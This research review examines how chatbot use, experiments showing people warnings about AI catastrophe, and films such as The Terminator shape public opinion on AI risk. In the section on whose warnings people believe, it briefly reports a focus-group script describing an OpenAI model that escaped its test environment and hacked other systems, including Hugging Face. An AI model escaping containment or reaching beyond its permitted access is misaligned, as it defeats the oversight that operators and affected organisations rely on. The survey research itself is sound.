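Something like this may be happening in the United States. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, asked people who do not use chatbots why they don't. Six in ten gave lack of interest as a major reason, and the next most common reasons were worries about privacy and accuracy. Only 5% thought they were highly likely to use a chatbot in the next year, and 40% thought they were not at all likely to. As people without strong objections take up chatbots, those who dislike AI will make up a growing share of non-users.

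Politics also affects who uses AI regularly. In YouGov's March 2026 poll, 28% of very conservative Americans used AI regularly, compared with 18% of very liberal ones, and conservatives were more likely to expect good effects from it. Some of regular users' optimism may therefore come from their politics. Politics may also partly explain why frequent users trust generative AI more and see less risk in it, a common finding that *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) repeats from earlier research.

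### Following the same people

Researchers can deal with part of this problem by questioning the same people before and after they start using chatbots. In the spring of 2022, before ChatGPT existed, a Danish team asked people in central Denmark whether the benefits of AI in healthcare outweighed the risks, and in 2024 it asked 5,899 of them again. By then a fifth had tried ChatGPT. In 2022, 62% of these future users had thought the benefits were greater, compared with 35% of the others. Much of the difference between users and non-users therefore predated ChatGPT.

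Trying ChatGPT may still have changed some minds. Among people who were unsure in 2022, 29% of those who then tried it came to see mainly benefits, compared with 14% of those who did not. Trying it made little difference to people who already had a view, except that they were less likely to become unsure. The participants were about 65 on average, nearly half had diabetes, and the question was only about healthcare. But YouGov's 2023 poll shows a similar pattern on policy. Frequent users were at least as likely as other Americans to support a pause in AI development, more likely to oppose one, and much less likely to be unsure. Experience seems to reduce uncertainty more reliably than it makes people favourable to AI.

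Feelings about AI may also fade with long use. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) followed 114 people for more than a year. They came to rate themselves as more dependent on AI, while their average score for positive attitudes fell from 3.84 to 3.65 and for negative attitudes from 3.45 to 3.17. This looks like people getting used to a tool, but the study had no comparison group of non-users, whose attitudes might have changed in the same way.

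*The next media-fueled moral technology panic* (Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues, 2025) reports repeated surveys of a Dutch panel during 2023 and compares the panel's views with Dutch news coverage of ChatGPT. People quickly became aware of ChatGPT, but they did not become clearly more alarmed about its effects on society, and exposure to news about it made no lasting difference to their views. Hearing about a chatbot makes people less familiar with it than using one does, so this result is only weak evidence about direct experience.

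### Assigning people to use a chatbot

Experiments can separate the effect of using chatbots from differences between people who choose to use them and people who don't. In the most informative one for existential risk, *Rage Against the Machine*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) recruited 1,041 working-age adults in Britain who had ChatGPT accounts. In July 2023, they randomly assigned 504 of them to use ChatGPT for three tasks and the other 537 to do the tasks without it. The tasks were to improve a rude work email full of mistakes, judge two essays on universal basic income, and answer questions about a difficult text. Half of the participants finished the whole survey within about 28 minutes.

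Afterwards, 49% of those who had worked without ChatGPT agreed that AI "poses a serious threat to humanity". The share was 10 points lower among those told to use it, with a margin of error of about six points either way. Support for government limits on some forms of AI was 67% without ChatGPT and 8 points lower with it. The ChatGPT group was also 7 or 8 points more likely to say that AI products had more benefits than drawbacks. Fear of losing one's own job to technology did not change.

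These are large effects for less than half an hour's work, and they fit the affect heuristic, since people who had just found AI useful also thought it less dangerous. ChatGPT had helped them with tasks that carried a bonus for the best performers. The tasks provided no evidence about whether a far more capable system might escape human control. But "a serious threat to humanity" is vague, and some participants may have been thinking of unemployment or disinformation.

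It is also unclear whether the effect would last, or appear at all today. The researchers asked their questions minutes after the tasks. Two-thirds of the participants were men and about four-fifths had degrees. All had ChatGPT accounts, though 23% said they never used it and only 30% used it weekly. The University of St.Gallen's *Does AI change what people expect from government* (2025) cautions that ChatGPT was still new in mid-2023, and that people may feel more at risk of losing their jobs as AI becomes more powerful and companies use it more.

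A smaller experiment suggests that the effect does not extend so far. *First interactions with generative chatbots shape local but not global sentiments* (Schmidt, Bersch and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 220 people in April 2023, when many had little or no experience of chatbots. A short conversation with a chatbot based on GPT-3.5 made people less afraid of that chatbot and of AI in some familiar uses, such as medicine. It did not reduce their fear of AI in more abstract or speculative areas, or change their hopes for AI's benefits to society. Because an AI catastrophe is highly speculative, these results suggest that a short chat would barely affect fear of one. However, the sample was small. If the researchers had split it equally and asked a yes-or-no question, the margin of error on the difference would have been about 13 percentage points, enough to hide an effect as large as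 the British one.

How people use a chatbot also affects their attitudes to AI. In *Use matters*, Flaßhoff, Anicker and Marcinkowski (2025) had participants spend three 20-minute sessions with ChatGPT in a laboratory. Using it made them more accepting of AI, especially when they explored it with some guidance and without a practical task to finish. This kind of use also encouraged the belief that technology can solve all major problems. Many people who fear AI also expect it to become very powerful, but doubt that anyone will be able to control it. The same sessions might therefore frighten someone who had already heard the warnings, though the experiment did not test this.

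Researchers have run longer trials, but to answer different questions:

- In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), 981 people used a chatbot for four weeks, and the researchers measured loneliness, time spent with other people and emotional dependence.
- *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports a 28-day trial in which talking to ChatGPT every day changed people's preferences about AI support, even when they had not chosen to use it that way.
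- *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared three weeks of talking to Replika, a companion chatbot, with three weeks of word games, and looked at people's social lives.
- *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025) followed 149 people for five weeks and found that those told to use AI for emotional conversations became more attached to it.

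These trials show that researchers can get people to use a chatbot daily for a month. None was designed to measure views on AI's danger to society or on regulation. No study described here measured views on existential risk after assigning people to use AI. The British question about a threat to humanity comes closest.

### What happened when half the country started using chatbots

In Pew Research Center's *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (2026), 49% of American adults said in February 2026 that they used chatbots, up from 33% in 2024. Pew changed the question between the two surveys, so the true rise may be somewhat different. Still, 40% expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next twenty years, while 16% expected a positive one. The table shows the growth in use alongside the change in Pew's yearly measure of concern.

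| Age | Used chatbots in 2024 | Used chatbots in 2026 | Change in concern, 2024 to 2026 | Expect a negative effect on society, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 55% | 66% | up 16 points | 48% |
| 30–49 | 41% | 61% | up 4 points | 39% |
| 50–64 | 25% | 42% | down 9 points | 38% |
| 65 and over | 12% | 23% | no change | 35% |

Across age groups, growth in chatbot use does not match changes in concern about AI. Use grew most among people aged 30 to 49, whose concern rose slightly. It grew almost as fast among those aged 50 to 64, who became much less concerned. People under 30 use chatbots the most, and their views of AI have worsened the fastest.

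But flat national concern does not prove that chatbot use has no effect. Suppose that starting to use a chatbot made every new user 10 points less likely to be worried, as in the British experiment. Since 16% of adults took up chatbots between 2024 and 2026, national concern would have fallen by only 1.6 points, too little for most polls to detect. If all the remaining non-users started too, it would fall by about five more points. News about jobs or a change in party politics could easily hide an effect of that size.

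Gallup's *The AI Paradox* (2026) found that AI use among Americans aged 14 to 29 was about the same as a year earlier, with 51% using it at least weekly. Over that year, the share who felt excited about AI fell from 36% to 22% and the share who felt angry rose from 22% to 31%, according to Axios' *Gen Z's fading AI hype* (2026). Because use was steady, a wave of new users cannot explain the change. Zach Hrynowski, a researcher at Gallup, suggests that the anger may come from worsening prospects for entry-level workers, and notes that the oldest members of the group are the angriest. Direct experience with chatbots may add to the anger. Pew found that 20% of adults under 30 think chatbots hurt their creativity, almost as many as the 25% who think they help it, while older adults were more clearly positive.

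The familiarity hypothesis therefore holds for AI only in a limited form. Trying a chatbot probably makes people somewhat warmer towards AI for a while, particularly if they had no firm opinion before. The broader prediction, that the public will relax as use spreads, has so far failed in the United States. On catastrophe, a gap among users in 2023 points towards more fear, while a single experimental question points towards less. The experiment deserves more weight because it assigned ChatGPT use at random, but participants used the 2023 version for less than half an hour. Using a much more capable system for months could increase fear if its abilities make the warnings easier to believe. To find out, researchers would have to give randomly chosen non-users a current chatbot for several months, then compare their views on extinction with those of a similar group without one.

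## Experiments that show people warnings about AI catastrophe

In experiments, people who read a warning about AI catastrophe usually end up modestly more worried than people who do not. But messages about extinction rank last when campaigners ask people what would move them to act, and the most frightening article does not produce the most support for regulation. These results conflict less than they seem to, because people can come to see a danger as greater without wanting to do anything about it, and they can want regulation without believing in the danger.

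### Catastrophe headlines and present harms

Critics often argue that warnings about extinction from AI distract people from harm that AI already does, such as biased decisions and disinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people, and registered their hypotheses in advance so that they could not choose them to fit the results. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They randomly assigned each person to read five headlines with short introductions about AI catastrophe, five about present harms, five about benefits, or nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they differed in topic but not in style.

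The table compares people who saw the catastrophe headlines with people who saw none. Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses, enough to produce three or four apparent effects by chance even if no headline had any effect, so they also used a stricter test that allows for this. Only the results marked "clear" passed it.

| What people rated | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause a catastrophe (1 to 5) | up 0.28, clear | not asked | up 0.25, clear |
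| AI's capability to cause present harms (1 to 5) | up 0.18, clear | not asked | up 0.12, unclear |
| How serious present harms would be (1 to 10) | not asked | down 0.42, borderline | up 0.11, unclear |
| How likely present harms are (1 to 10) | not asked | up 0.36, unclear | up 0.07, unclear |

A rise of 0.25 on a five-point scale is equivalent to one person in four moving up one point. The only sign that the warnings distracted people from present harms is the drop in May, which did not recur in the larger June experiment. Whichever headlines people saw, they thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than a catastrophe.

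The effect on beliefs about catastrophe is clear only for a vaguely worded question. People rated how likely AI was to cause a harm "or be capable of causing" it, so they could give a higher answer without thinking the harm would happen. When participants in the June experiment answered the same question on a ten-point scale, the rise was 0.31, which is not clear evidence of an effect. People also rated a catastrophe, if it happened, as about as serious as present harms. Few people can really think human extinction is no worse than biased software, so many were probably using the scale loosely.

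The experiments also test only whether the warnings distract the public from other dangers. Someone filling in a survey can rate two dangers highly, but a regulator with a fixed budget has to choose between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that Hoes and Gilardi's result leaves open whether talk of extinction diverts funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Other versions of the argument don't involve the public's worries at all, such as the claim that extinction warnings increase hype and investment or make technology executives more prominent. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions whether the warnings had either effect. A simpler explanation for the hype is that ChatGPT's success drew in investors, and the rush to build AI then made people worry about extinction.

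### Asking the same people before and after

Much of the other evidence comes from campaigners, who tend to survey people before and after a warning without a comparison group. Existential Risk Observatory's *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication* reports ten surveys from early 2023, each with 50 American or Dutch participants. Each group read a news article or watched a video about the danger. The average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

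The researchers also asked people to list three events that might cause human extinction. According to the Observatory, more than 90% did not mention AI or robots at first. In a YouGov poll that April, by contrast, 46% said they were concerned about AI ending the human race. After the article or video, between 26% and 64% of each group, depending on the item, added AI to their list or moved it up. Part of this rise may have come from AI being fresh in people's minds, or from people guessing what answer the researchers hoped for.

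People's estimates can also move for no good reason. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes an informal American poll by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. Each person gave a probability that very advanced AI would wipe out or disempower humanity, read one of eleven arguments, and gave a probability again. The second number was higher for 20% of people, lower for 15% and the same for 65%. The average rose by 1.3 percentage points, much less than in the Observatory's surveys. One of the eleven was a dummy argument that AI might contribute a lot to music production. People rated it the third most compelling, but it was the third worst at raising their estimates.

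The same poll suggests that warnings are much less persuasive when people also read counterarguments. In a first round of 40 people, each argument came with counterarguments, and 21 people lowered their estimate while only 7 raised it. When the pollsters removed the counterarguments, estimates rose overall. Studies that show people only a warning therefore probably exaggerate its effect. In April 2023, however, support for pausing AI development hardly changed when YouGov added the critics' reply to its question.

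A longer and more balanced presentation can still raise estimates, at least in a sympathetic audience. In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone, spoke at Harvard University for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him and raised objections for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. Kestin and Soares asked attendees before and after the event for the probability that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies carried on largely unimpeded. Of about 180 people present, 89 answered both times, and their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9% (Kestin and Soares, 2026, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*).

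| How much people had heard of the arguments | Number | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | up 12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | up 10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | up 3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | down 4 points |

Zaller's model predicts this pattern, since people who already hold many considerations on a subject have less reason to change their view when they hear one more. But the 60% of newcomers is only nine people, and the 20% of experts is two. The audience had also chosen to spend an evening on the subject, and 93% of them agreed beforehand that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If some of them left because the talk had not persuaded them, the average change is too high. Kestin and Soares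 acknowledge that attendees may have felt social pressure to report a higher estimate after the talk, even though the poll was anonymous.

Asking people how much their views have changed gives even weaker evidence. Noah Wilson, who wants a mass movement for AI safety, gave 100 Americans one of four short texts, and 79% said the text had made them more concerned about catastrophic risks. Wilson had not measured their concern beforehand, and 20 of them were friends and family. *We've automated x-risk-pilling people* describes a campaigners' chatbot that argues with visitors about extinction and then asks them to rate how much it changed their minds. Its makers worry that the people who leave a rating may not be typical of its users.

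Researchers can reduce some of these problems without much expense. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), for example, includes pairs of similar questions instead of identical ones in its before-and-after surveys, so that people cannot just repeat or adjust their earlier answer.

### Fear, hope and support for regulation

Johanna Roniger's *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* describes an experiment for a master's dissertation at Oxford that compared emotional appeals. The experiment randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to read either nothing or one of three articles, all of which explained that AI might cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. One article covered only the dangers, another stressed promising efforts to reduce them, and the third moved from fear to hope.

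The frightening article raised people's sense of the danger most. Among its readers, 9% called the existential risk "extremely high", compared with 2% of people who read nothing, and its readers were a third as likely as that group to call the risk "extremely low". It also increased support for a six-month pause in some AI development the most. All three articles increased support for a federal agency to oversee AI. Average support for the agency was highest among readers of the hopeful article, but the differences among the three were too small to rule out chance. The frightening and hopeful articles both made people slightly more likely to say that they would read more about the risks or raise them in conversation.

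Readers' beliefs about whether regulation works, and how credible they found the article, may help explain why the hopeful article did so well on regulation while frightening people least. Roniger found that support for regulation was higher among people who thought it would work and among those who found their article credible, and readers found the frightening article less credible. But people who think regulation works may have favoured it before they read anything, because the study randomly assigned only the articles. There was also only one article of each kind, so something other than its mood might explain its effect. This was Roniger's first study of the kind, and Roniger says that it tested too many things without firm hypotheses and asks readers to treat the results with caution.

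Warnings about less extreme dangers also seem to change beliefs more than views on policy. In May 2024, American researchers gave people a mock news article of about 400 words on the benefits of AI, a similar article on its risks, or only a one-sentence definition. The article on risks covered everyday matters such as health care, jobs and schools. On seven-point scales, it made people's expectations of AI's effects 0.80 points more negative, but raised the importance they gave to federal regulation by only 0.21 points. The article on benefits made expectations 0.40 points more positive and did not reduce support for regulation.

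The comparison with people who read no article has a flaw. The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but they could not apply that filter to people who had none to read. This left 1,330 people in the no-article group and fewer than 900 in each of the others. Careless readers may hold different views of AI, in which case removing them from only two groups would distort the results. The same filter applied to readers of both articles, though, and their expectations still differed by 1.2 points.

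Stories about one person may raise concern about AI slightly more than statistics do. Researchers had 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read about harms such as deepfakes and AI-designed chemical weapons. Every version raised concern, and versions with an individual victim raised it a little more than versions with statistics. Human extinction hasn't happened, so anyone warning about it has to invent the story, which may make it less credible.

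### What moves people to act

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports the most pessimistic result for extinction warnings. It surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025 to find out which messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. The survey used three messages on each of six themes: children, extinction, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Jobs came first and children also did well. Extinction came last overall, and last or second to last in most demographic groups, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

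This method forces people to choose, which stops them from calling every message important. But some theme must then come last, even if all six would persuade people. The test had no comparison group that saw no message, so it cannot show that warnings about extinction leave people unmoved, or that messages about jobs would get anyone to sign a petition. Three messages per theme are also too few to represent it. One badly received line about an AI therapist lowered the average for mental health, which would otherwise have scored in the middle.

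Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that extinction does badly because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and engage less with dangers that they can't connect to their own lives. These explanations come from earlier psychology, and the study did not test them. Roniger's frightening article affected perceived risk more than the gentler ones did, which is hard to explain if people dismiss warnings mainly because they can't bear to think about death. The lack of a personal connection seems a better explanation, because people can believe a warning and still do nothing about it if they don't connect it to their own lives. This would also fit The Argument's finding that most voters who expect extinction rank other issues higher.

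Europeans may be similar. Trippenbach and colleagues also describe a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. In that survey, 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships, but respondents ranked AI itself below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

A campaign about jobs may not lead to political action either. In focus groups, people cared a lot about jobs but rarely saw a threat to their own as a political issue, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. It is also unclear whether people who joined a campaign to protect jobs or children would go on to support the measures that matter most for preventing extinction, such as limits on training the most powerful systems. Trippenbach and colleagues expect such campaigns to create demand for regulation in general, but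 the message test did not measure support for particular policies.

### Who is believed

Testing whose warnings people believe requires giving everyone the same warning and changing only the name attached to it. None of the extinction experiments described here did that. In the closest comparison, researchers attributed claims about AI's effect on the environment to either a scientist or a journalist, and the source made very little difference. It might matter more for warnings about extinction, because people have less experience of their own to judge by and may rely more on the speaker.

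Other studies change the speaker and the message together. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes a survey that randomly gave AI experts either a neutral magazine article or one of three warnings, written by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the software engineer Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. Because the three warnings differ in content and style, this design can compare the texts but can't isolate the effect of each writer's reputation. Similarly, the Existential Risk Observatory found that videos raised estimates more than articles did, but the videos featured Elon Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking, so either fame or the medium could be responsible.

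Telling people what experts think has worked badly so far. In the AI Impacts poll, the argument from expert opinion was the least effective at raising estimates of the risk, behind even a dummy argument about music. The argument was that experts gave extinction a substantial probability, such as 5%, but respondents' starting estimates had a mean of 24% and a median of 11%. As one reader of the results pointed out, people may have moved towards the experts' figure. Wilson's text on expert concern did not differ reliably in effect from the other three texts, but each text had only about 25 readers, so the study could have detected only a large difference.

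Americans also trust AI scientists less than other scientists. ScienceBlog's *Americans trust AI scientists less than climate experts* reports trustworthiness ratings of 2.97 for AI scientists and 3.62 for climate scientists, with the public about as sceptical of AI scientists in 2025 as in 2024. How people respond when told that most climate scientists agree may therefore be a poor guide to how they would respond to the same statement about AI researchers, who in any case agree much less about extinction.

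Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in which people turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened to a script. In July 2026 the script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who run companies that build AI, had warned about it. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. In August Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of an OpenAI model that escaped from its test environment and hacked others, including the AI company Hugging Face. This was much more persuasive, and most participants had not heard of the incident before.

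An event may well be better evidence than a warning, because listeners can suspect a company head of exaggerating to promote a product. But the August script also made other changes, such as admitting that the danger sounded like science fiction, and it was tested on separate groups with no comparison. Focus groups are small, and people in them influence each other. A more robust finding is that in July people supported all six policies they heard about, including a "kill switch" for a crisis, whether or not they feared a future catastrophe.

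### Why some people reject the warning

The best-known warning is a single sentence that the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published in May 2023. Hundreds of researchers and company leaders signed it, agreeing that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other large risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. In one survey, 59% of Americans agreed with the sentence and 26% disagreed. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* then asked a new sample to explain their answers and sorted the explanations of the 31% who disagreed. One answer could contain several reasons.

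| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 22% |
| People will stay in control of AI | 9% |
| AI has benefits | 9% |
| AI is not capable of it, for instance because it has no feelings | 5% |
| The idea comes from science fiction | 3% |

The most common objection was to how AI was ranked against other problems, not to the idea that it is dangerous. Many people thought it absurd to compare AI to nuclear war, but some of them might still support action on AI. Rethink Priorities suggests that the comparison could provoke a backlash, but it did not test this with an experiment, and the same sentence without the comparison might have drawn just as many objections. Younger people were more likely than older people to say that other problems mattered more (43% against 28%),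 and climate change was a particularly common example.

Many people who said that AI was not yet dangerous thought this was reason enough not to prioritise it now. Those who signed the statement would reply that preparation has to start before a system becomes dangerous. Factual corrections could address some of the rarer objections, such as the belief that a program can only do what its programmers tell it to, but they would have little effect overall because few people gave those reasons. People may also have thought of their reasons after forming their opinions, in which case answering them would change nothing.

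### How long the effects last

All the experiments described here measured opinion immediately or very soon after the message, so none can show whether the change lasted even a week. The Existential Risk Observatory cites earlier research suggesting that about half of such an effect tends to persist. If so, the 6.8-point rise in its own experiment would shrink to about 3.4 points, and the true figure could be lower because the experiment had no comparison group.

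Research on other subjects shows that some changes do last. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024) reports that conversations with a chatbot reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20%, and that the effect remained two months later. *Durable attitude change using active processing* measured attitudes up to 18 weeks after people had talked with an AI that tried to persuade them. Most changes lasted a week. After seven weeks, only arguments in the form of a story still had an effect, though some overall change remained at 18 weeks.

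These conversations require people to think and reply, so the effect of an ordinary news warning probably fades faster. In an American experiment on election rumours, AI-written messages that rebutted the rumours in advance immediately raised confidence in the national election, but the researchers found no lasting gain of that size after the vote. But people may hear dozens of warnings about AI in a year, along with replies from critics, and an experiment with a single message cannot show whether the effects add up or people stop paying attention.

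## Fiction and film

People who think the public's fear of AI is exaggerated often blame *The Terminator*, the 1984 film in which a military computer system called Skynet tries to wipe out humanity. Nanotechnology enthusiasts have made the same complaint about Michael Crichton's novel *Prey*, as have enthusiasts for genetically modified crops about the nickname "Frankenfood". There is fair evidence that films give people a picture of the danger, little evidence that they make people think it more likely, and almost none that they change what people want governments to do.

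This evidence is limited when it comes to AI. Most of it comes from single surveys and interviews, and none of the studies described here showed people a film about hostile AI and then asked them how likely human extinction was.

### Where the picture comes from

*Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022) reports a March 2020 survey that asked 1,936 Americans for the first thing that came to mind when they thought about AI. More than a quarter mentioned robots and 11% mentioned science fiction, but only 35 people, or about 2%, named *The Terminator* or Skynet. British answers were similar. In *Scary Robots* (Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, 2019), 622 people explained how they would describe AI to a friend. A quarter mentioned robots, 14 mentioned fiction, and two of those 14 named *The Terminator*.

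These counts probably understate the influence of films, because most people typed only a few words and someone who writes "robots" may be picturing a film. Longer interviews reveal much more of it. For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 students of non-technical subjects in Budapest, half in 2021–22 and half in 2024–25. Fifty mentioned science fiction without prompting, although 45 of the 60 said they did not like the genre. When asked to describe a very bad future, many named *The Terminator* or *The Matrix* and assumed this needed no explanation. One student said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." Students found good futures harder to describe and mostly talked about easier housework or better healthcare.

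The interviewers asked separately what the students expected to happen, and films had much less influence on their answers. Most students thought the films greatly exaggerated a real problem. Only two considered them highly realistic, and six dismissed them entirely. The second group, interviewed after ChatGPT appeared, relied less on films and more on their own use of AI, and talked more about misinformation and jobs.

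Sixty students from one city are not a representative national sample, but the films they named are known in many other countries. For *Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence*, Bode, Huelss and colleagues (2024) surveyed people in France, India, Japan and the United States about stories of AI weapons. Vicsek and Pinter conclude from this and similar research that Western fiction shapes ideas about AI around the world, and that local differences are clearest in some Asian countries.

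### Whether films make the danger seem likely

Cave and colleagues also asked people who had heard of AI to judge eight common stories about it. The story closest to *The Terminator* was that AI might enable computers to become more powerful than us. In the table, "concerned" means a score of 1 to 3 on a ten-point scale from concerned to excited, and "likely" means a score of 8 to 10 on a scale of likelihood.

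| What AI might do | Had heard the story | Concerned | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace people in jobs and relationships | 55% | 51% | 35% |
| Make daily life easier | 53% | 13% | 48% |
| Make computers more powerful than people | 44% | 45% | 30% |
| Provide smarter weapons | 30% | 34% | 42% |
| Make people prefer AI's company to human company | 20% | 51% | 18% |
| Let people live forever | 19% | 21% | 19% |
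| Become the perfect friend | 16% | 30% | 18% |
| Turn people into something more like machines | 13% | 38% | 12% |

People generally found the more widely heard stories more likely. Repetition may make a story believable, but journalists and screenwriters may also prefer stories that already sound plausible. The survey cannot separate these two explanations, and it counted stories heard in the news or in conversation as well as those seen in films.

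People's concern about a story did not depend on having heard it before. Only a fifth had heard that we might come to prefer AI's company, but as many people worried about this as about the much better known threat to jobs and relationships. This fits Slovic's psychometric model, in which merely describing a danger can alarm people.

Brewer and colleagues looked for a link between watching science fiction and opinions about AI by surveying Americans, then interviewing 1,205 of them again six months later. How often people watched science fiction predicted neither their initial support for AI nor any change in it. Among fans, those who followed technology news ended up more favourable to AI, while those who often discussed technology ended up less favourable. But these and one other combination of habits explained less than 1% of the variation in people's later attitudes.

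*Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (Nader, Toprac and colleagues, 2022) reports a 2020 survey of 1,222 Americans. People who got information about AI from entertainment were no more likely than others to say that it could take over the world. Among people who found entertainment's portrayal of AI realistic, 24% said it could, compared with 19% of those who found it unrealistic. The paper reports this difference as statistically significant, but with only 455 people in one group and 175 in the other, it could easily be due to chance. People who found the portrayals realistic were also much more likely to be optimistic about AI's future, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that films mainly frighten people.

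One reason may be that many fictional machines are friendly. When Nader and colleagues asked which images of AI came to mind, more people chose helpful robots than killer robots. In an experiment by the psychologist Markus Appel and colleagues, people who watched a full-length film with a humanlike robot in a main role understood such robots better afterwards than people who watched a different film. That understanding was linked to a more welcoming attitude towards them.

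In a survey of 151 students at an Indian university, 67.5% called science fiction films a main influence on their views of AI. But people are poor judges of where their opinions came from. Among students in Budapest, seven of the eight who denied any influence had brought up science fiction themselves.

Timing is another difficulty for the claim. Killer computers have appeared in well-known films since *2001: A Space Odyssey* in 1968, but Pew's measure of general concern jumped in 2023. Perhaps films had given people an idea that they took seriously only once ChatGPT could hold a conversation. Some of the Budapest students said that recent progress in AI had made science fiction look more realistic.

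### "Killer robots" and policy

The best test of whether fiction changes people's views on policy is a survey experiment on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. Campaigners for a ban call these weapons "killer robots", and opponents of the ban accuse the campaigners of using science fiction to scare people. Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter published the experiment in 2018 and describe it in an article for the political science website Good Authority.

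Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter asked 1,000 Americans which popular films and series they had seen from a list that included several with killer robots. Half answered this before the questions about weapons, so that science fiction would be fresh in their minds, and half answered it afterwards. Some people also read about "killer robots" and others about "autonomous weapons". Neither the order of the questions nor the name significantly changed opinion among the public as a whole. Carpenter's earlier research had also found that the name of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots did not change support for a ban.

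People who had seen a great deal of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and their opposition was stronger if they had answered the film questions first. The first difference may reflect the kind of person who becomes a fan. The second is better evidence of an effect because the question order was randomly assigned, though it appeared only in a small part of the sample. When people explained their views in their own words, few mentioned fiction and most gave moral or military reasons.

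This experiment reminded people of films they had already seen, so it cannot measure the effect of watching such films over a lifetime. With about 500 people in each group, it could also have missed a difference of five percentage points on a yes-or-no question.

Images from films may matter more when they accompany a warning. Brewer and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that combined texts about AI with pictures. Support for AI was lowest among people who read about its dangers and saw menacing machines such as Skynet, and highest among those who read about progress and saw friendly robots. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (Jones and Paris, 2018) reports three experiments with popular dystopian fiction. According to PoliSciData's *Dystopian Fiction Fans Might Actually Welcome Violence*, the stories increased support for radical and violent political action. This is a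 general effect on how people think about protest, and is only weak evidence of whether they would support a law on AI.

### Two disaster films

Films about nuclear war and climate change offer better evidence of how one widely seen story can affect public beliefs, because researchers surveyed the public before and after the films appeared.

About 100 million people watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on the United States, when ABC broadcast it on 20 November 1983. Campaigners for a freeze on nuclear weapons organised viewing parties, and supporters of the government's policy feared that the film would turn the public against it. Overpeck (2012), in *Remember! It's Only a Movie!*, concludes that the film drew many Americans into the debate but had little effect on opinion about a freeze. Support for a freeze had already reached eight in ten in some polls by 1982,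 so it had little room to grow.

Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986), in *Before and after the day after*, telephoned random samples of Americans on the evening of the broadcast, some before it and some after. The short gap helps isolate the film's effect, but both samples had already been exposed to weeks of publicity, so the study could miss the effect of the controversy around the film.

Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast of *The Day After* and again afterwards, and found larger changes. The film and the controversy around it affected how much people thought about nuclear war and how likely they thought it was. People became less hopeful of surviving a war and less confident that their own political actions could help prevent one. Even so, more of them intended to take part in anti-nuclear activities, especially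 if they had watched the film.

Many of these changes also appeared among people who had not watched. Schofield and Pavelchak attribute this to the publicity, as social amplification of risk would predict. But the superpowers were also in a tense dispute that autumn over American missiles in West Germany. Without a comparison group that neither event had reached, nobody can tell how much of the change came from the film.

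The film may have had more influence through one viewer, President Ronald Reagan, who saw it about a month before it aired and wrote in his diary that it "left me greatly depressed". Craig (2023), in *The Day After*, counts the film among the events of that autumn that led Reagan to reverse his rhetoric and policy towards the Soviet Union. The diary only partly supports this, because in the rest of the entry, quoted by Mental Floss, Reagan concluded that the country must do everything it could "to have a deterrent". Soviet forces also nearly mistook a NATO exercise for a real attack that November, so the film was at most one reason among several for the change.

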